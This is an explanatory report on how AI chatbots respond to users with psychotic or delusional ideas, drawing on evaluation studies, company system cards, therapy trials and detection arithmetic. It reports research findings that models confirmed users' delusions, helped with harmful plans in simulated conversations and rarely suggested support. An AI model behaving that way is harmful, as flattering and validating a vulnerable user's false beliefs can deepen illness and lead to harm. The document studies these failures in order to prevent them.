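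Clinicians take a similar approach. They learn to challenge distorted beliefs gently, and Olisaeloka and colleagues contrast them with chatbots on this point. Metacognitive training, a short course for people with psychosis, is even less direct. Trainers begin with thinking habits such as overconfidence and leave the patient's own delusion for later, hoping that doubt about the habit will spread to the belief (Penney, Sauvé and colleagues, 2022, *Immediate and Sustained Outcomes and Moderators Associated With Metacognitive Training for Psychosis*). But a clinician can also see that a patient is frightened, speak to the family and arrange another appointment. A chatbot has only what the person types, so its suggestion to talk to somebody matters more than its arguments.

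### How chatbots respond to psychotic ideas

For *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, Shen and colleagues (2026) wrote 79 prompts containing psychotic symptoms, based on an interview for assessing psychosis risk, and 79 ordinary prompts for comparison. In late August 2025, they collected one reply to each prompt from each of three versions of ChatGPT. Blinded clinicians rated the 474 replies as completely, somewhat or not at all appropriate.

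In the preprint, the odds of an inappropriate reply were about 26 times as high for psychotic prompts as for ordinary ones with the free version, and 8.5 times as high with GPT-5, then the default for paying users. Odds 26 times as high don't mean 26 times as many inappropriate replies. If 5% of replies to ordinary prompts were inappropriate, for example, the figure for psychotic prompts would be 58% with the free version and 31% with GPT-5. Replies were worse for prompts that showed grandiosity or disorganized speech than for those that showed delusions.

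The free version was worst at handling symptoms. JAMA Network's news release on the study points out that people at risk of psychosis may be poorer than average. They may therefore be more likely to use that version.

The study can't show what happens in a long conversation because each prompt stood alone. In *The Psychogenic Machine*, Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues (2025) simulated 16 conversations in which a user starts out lonely or curious, develops a delusion over 12 messages and then plans to act on it. They wrote the conversations in pairs, with an explicit version in which the user states the belief openly and an implicit version in which the user hides it behind a request that looks harmless. For instance, someone who thinks a radio presenter is calling her might ask only for the station's address.

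When results from the eight tested models were pooled, the models on average confirmed more delusions, helped more with harmful plans and suggested help less often in implicit conversations than in explicit ones. In 51 of the 128 conversations, the model never suggested that the user seek support. The table gives average scores by type of delusion.

| Type of delusion | Confirmed the delusion (0 to 2) | Helped with a harmful plan (0 to 2) | Times it suggested support (out of 6) |
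|---|---|---|---|
| Romantic | 0.74 | 0.55 | 3.16 |
| Grandiose | 1.13 | 0.82 | 2.52 |
| Referential | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.69 |

Models confirmed referential delusions less than other kinds of delusion, but they hardly ever suggested that users with referential delusions talk to anyone. A likely reason is that the models mostly suggested support when a story involved self-harm, and seldom when it involved property damage or financial ruin. A user who thinks the news is addressing her may not seem to be in danger.

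The referential scores come from only four of the 16 conversations. They also seem to leave out a story called "The Unseen Connections", whose title suggests a theme close to ideas of reference. In the implicit version of that story, six of the eight models got the worst possible score for confirming the delusion. Another language model scored the replies and gave a 1 to any that neither confirmed nor challenged the belief, although some clinicians would respond that way in a first meeting.

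### Newer models and the companies' own tests

Both studies took place in 2025, and later models do better on the companies' tests. OpenAI updated GPT-5 in October 2025, after Shen and colleagues had finished testing. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*, the new version followed the company's policies in 92% of more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* reports that the previous GPT-5 followed them in 27% of conversations with signs of psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms.

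That comparison somewhat overstates the update's improvement. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that the company built the test around cases its existing models handled badly, so the older model was bound to score low. Experts who compared 677 replies found 39% fewer undesired ones from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model matched or outperformed its predecessor on every safety evaluation. Its tests for gradually emerging danger concern self-harm and violence. The mental health section of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 covers suicide, self-harm and disordered eating. Anthropic has discussed delusions separately, together with sycophancy, in *Protecting well-being of users*, so the two companies are hard to compare on delusions.

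Anthropic has also tested whether a newer model can recover after taking over a conversation about suicide or self-harm that an older Claude model handled badly. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time, compared with 36% for Opus 4.1. DelusionEval used much the same method for delusions. A third test, *"AI Psychosis" in Context*, used a 116-turn conversation with a user who believed that reality was a simulation. 404 Media reports that GPT-4o, Grok and Gemini were the riskiest models, in contrast to the newer GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

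All these tests score what the model wrote, and a reply can satisfy every rule and still leave the reader more certain.

### What treatment trials suggest

Psychologists use metacognitive training to try to change the habits of thought that may turn a coincidence into a conviction. Penney and colleagues combined 40 reports on the training, with 1,816 participants. Delusions improved by a moderate to large amount (g = 0.69), and the gains lasted up to a year. A later review of earlier meta-analyses, *Metacognitive training for psychosis (MCT)*, reports a similar benefit for delusions, hallucinations and related symptoms taken together (g = 0.47).

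The biases barely improved (g = 0.16), and even this may be an overestimate, because studies that found no effect were probably less likely to be published. Delusions improved four times as much, which is odd if the training works by correcting biases. Penney and colleagues suspect that tasks like the beads task measure the biases poorly. The training might also help in other ways, such as through regular contact with a sympathetic trainer.

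SlowMo, a therapy that teaches people to notice hasty thoughts and slow down, had similarly puzzling results. *Effects of SlowMo, a Blended Digital Therapy Targeting Reasoning, on Paranoia* (Garety, Ward and colleagues, 2021) randomly assigned 361 people with psychosis and lasting paranoia to usual care, either alone or with eight therapist sessions and a phone app. The main outcome was self-reported paranoia after 24 weeks, on a scale from 32 to 160. The SlowMo group scored 5.3 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance (d = 0.20, P = 0.06) and was about half what the trial was designed to detect. Several secondary measures of persecutory delusions did improve by small to moderate amounts.

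Ideas of reference improved less consistently. On the self-report scale, they were lower after 12 weeks but not clearly so after 24. On the interviewers' ratings, they were not clearly lower after 12 weeks but were after 24. Garety and colleagues suggest that some persecutory beliefs may have weakened into ideas of reference. A patient who used to think the neighbours were plotting might now only wonder whether they were talking about him. If so, patients could get better without having fewer ideas of reference.

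Jumping to conclusions barely changed, but patients came to see a greater chance that they were mistaken about their main belief. Both groups put that chance at about 35% at the start, and after 12 weeks the SlowMo group put it at 49% and the other group at 40%. This change statistically accounted for roughly 40% of the benefit at 12 weeks, but reduced worry accounted for about as much, and the trial couldn't separate the two effects.

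This suggests that a chatbot may help more by asking "Could you be wrong about this?" than by advising someone to wait for more evidence. However, the therapy did not clearly help patients come up with alternative explanations. According to the earlier calculations, even a sceptical person can become convinced if they don't think of the chatbot's memory as an explanation. A chatbot can offer that explanation, but nobody has tested whether people prone to psychosis accept it.

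There are good reasons to doubt that results from therapy carry over to a chatbot. The SlowMo patients were 43 years old on average, most had been in psychiatric care for over a decade, and they had agreed to work on their paranoia. Each session with a trained psychologist lasted about 75 minutes. The trial had no comparison group that got the same amount of attention, so the attention may explain some of the benefit. Chatbot users usually haven't agreed to work on paranoia, and they can start a new chat if they dislike an answer. The chatbot may also be part of a user's delusion, and then even a sensible denial can look like a coded message.

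### Remembering warning signs

Memory could help a chatbot detect that someone is becoming ill. A woman might ask on Monday what bees symbolize, on Wednesday how little sleep a person can manage on, and on Friday whether a company can put messages in headlines. Each question is harmless on its own, but only a system that connects them could detect a pattern.

OpenAI already does this for other dangers. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier conversations that a specially trained model writes. ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern, and OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and separate from ordinary personalization. They cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, but not psychosis.

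In tests that spread the warning signs over several conversations, safe replies from GPT-5.5 Instant increased by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so if these are relative gains, 39% could mean a rise from 60% to 83% or from 20% to 28%. The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but only 4.34 for factual accuracy, and an inaccurate note about psychosis could itself cause harm.

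Extending the notes to psychosis would conflict with keeping delusional beliefs out of memory, because a filter that drops every mention of signs also drops the evidence that the mentions are becoming more frequent. A company could avoid this by keeping a separate, short-lived safety note that the chatbot never uses in ordinary replies. The chatbot could then become more careful without bringing up the bees when she asks about selling the smoker.

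A note that someone may be psychotic would still raise a privacy problem, because it is a guess about their health, possibly one that no doctor or relative has made. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) found that researchers discuss data security as a harm and worry that a chatbot could manipulate people through weaknesses they had confided to it. For a user who already feels watched, finding a hidden file about their mental state would confirm the fear.

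It would be better to let users read the note and to limit it to things they have said. An entry such as "You wrote about signs on five days this week and said you slept three hours" gives the user a record to check, without the software making a diagnosis such as "Possible delusional disorder."

### What an alert is worth

Because psychosis is rare, most of the people flagged by even an accurate detector would not be ill. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, or 700 in a million. A detector that caught 90% of them (its sensitivity) and correctly passed over 99% of everyone else (its specificity) would flag 630 of those 700 people, along with about 10,000 others.

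| Per million users | Signs of psychosis or mania | No such signs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 630 | 9,993 | 10,623 |
| No alert | 70 | 989,307 | 989,377 |

Only 630 of the 10,623 alerts, or about 6%, are right. With 800 million weekly users, the detector would raise about 8.5 million alerts a week, about 8 million of them false. Specificity would have to reach about 99.94% for half the alerts to be right.

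A second check could help a great deal. If it were as accurate as the first and its errors were independent of the first's, about 85% of the people flagged by both checks would have signs, although requiring both flags would miss 19% of the people who have them. In practice the errors would overlap. Both checks could wrongly flag a novelist's draft about a man who gets messages from the radio, for the same reason.

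The 0.07% estimate comes from OpenAI's classifiers, and Diel and colleagues point out that nobody outside the company has verified them. A classifier with 99% specificity would flag about 1% of healthy users, so it couldn't produce a figure of 0.07% unless OpenAI corrected for false alarms. The company's classifiers may therefore be more than 99% specific.

If the same detector looked for ideas of reference instead, its alerts would be far more accurate. At the weekly rate of 13.4% in Heriot-Maitland and colleagues' survey, 93% of them would be right. But the alerts would be of little use, because the detector would flag about one user in eight, most of whom are well.

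How a company should respond to an alert depends on how much harm a false alert would do. If it switched off memory, limited chat time or contacted a relative after every alert in the table, it would do this to about 16 people without signs for every person who had them. Users might also learn to hide a diagnosis or a bad night from the chatbot, which would make the detector less sensitive.

Applying mild defaults to everyone avoids this problem. Most users lose almost nothing if a chatbot never confirms that there are hidden messages, says where a remembered detail came from and doesn't raise old beliefs unasked. These defaults also protect the 70 people in a million whom the detector misses. They won't be enough for somebody who is already severely ill, so alerts may still be useful if they lead to a small response that is easy to undo, such as switching to a more cautious model or asking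 about sleep.

Olisaeloka and colleagues recommend break prompts and sleep reminders when use becomes very intense, and want companies to explain when and why these safeguards appear. The explanation is especially important for users who are looking for signs, because they may wonder why the chatbot has told them to rest at that particular moment. A message such as "Everyone sees this after two hours" gives them an ordinary reason for the timing.

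### Plans made while well

Users could also decide for themselves what should happen if they become ill. In psychiatry, people can do this with an advance statement, a document written while they are well that sets out how they want others to treat them. According to Augustin and colleagues, Morrin and colleagues (2026) propose a digital version for chatbots.

After recovering, the woman might write: "If I start talking about signs from my father, don't agree with me. Remind me that this happened last autumn and that I was hardly sleeping. Ask me to ring my sister, and stop using anything you've stored about bees." Ms. A, whose belief about her dead brother came back after three months, might have found a note like this useful.

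Such a statement would also make detection easier. The chatbot would check for warning signs that she herself had named, and she would belong to a group of people who become ill far more often than the average user. If 2% of that group were relapsing in a given week (an invented figure), about 65% of the same detector's alerts would be correct, compared with 6% among all users.

When she falls ill, she may want to cancel the statement and tell the chatbot that she was wrong last year and that this time the signs are real. Letting her delete it immediately may leave her without its protection when she needs it, but refusing means a company overrules an adult because of something she wrote months ago. A delay of a few days before a cancellation takes effect might be a fair compromise, provided she chose the delay herself.

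ChatGPT already has a feature that works partly in this way. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes how an adult user can name one person whom the company may alert if the user seems to be at serious risk of self-harm. The contact must first accept the role, and the user can remove them at any time. ChatGPT tells the user that it may send an alert, and trained staff review the case before one is sent. The alert contains no chat transcripts. Extending the feature to psychosis would require choosing the contact carefully, because a relative such as a sister can become part of the delusion.

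### What clinicians can ask and what patients could lose

The staff who treated the Danish man barely asked about his chats. Shen and colleagues want clinicians to routinely ask about chatbot use, according to Psychiatric News' *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users' Psychotic Ideations*. Olisaeloka and colleagues suggest asking what the patient uses the chatbot for, how much they trust it, whether they treat it as a person, and whether they use it most when sleepless, intoxicated or under stress. They also suggest reading excerpts from the chats with the patient, agreeing on limits to use, and telling families to watch for withdrawal and mood changes.

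A clinician could easily add a question about whether the chatbot has ever brought up something the patient didn't expect, and then open the list of stored memories with them. If the list explains the reply, the patient's reaction to that explanation may show how firmly they hold the belief. The clinician and patient should save the conversations before deleting anything, because the Danish man's psychiatrist settled on a diagnosis only after reading his chat log.

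Simply telling patients to turn memory off would also take away its benefits. Many people with schizophrenia have trouble with memory and concentration, and a chatbot that stores their medication times, appointments and what calmed them last time could be a real help. They also wouldn't have to explain their illness again in every new chat. Nobody seems to have measured these benefits, so it isn't possible to weigh them against the risk.

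SlowMo depended on stored personal material. Patients and therapists wrote "safer thoughts" together, and the phone app saved them for patients to use when they felt afraid in daily life. Of the 140 patients whose app use the researchers could assess, 100 used it enough to count as following the programme. Barring people with a history of psychosis from personalized software would deny them tools like this one, and would also restrict people who have been well for years and can judge the risk for themselves.
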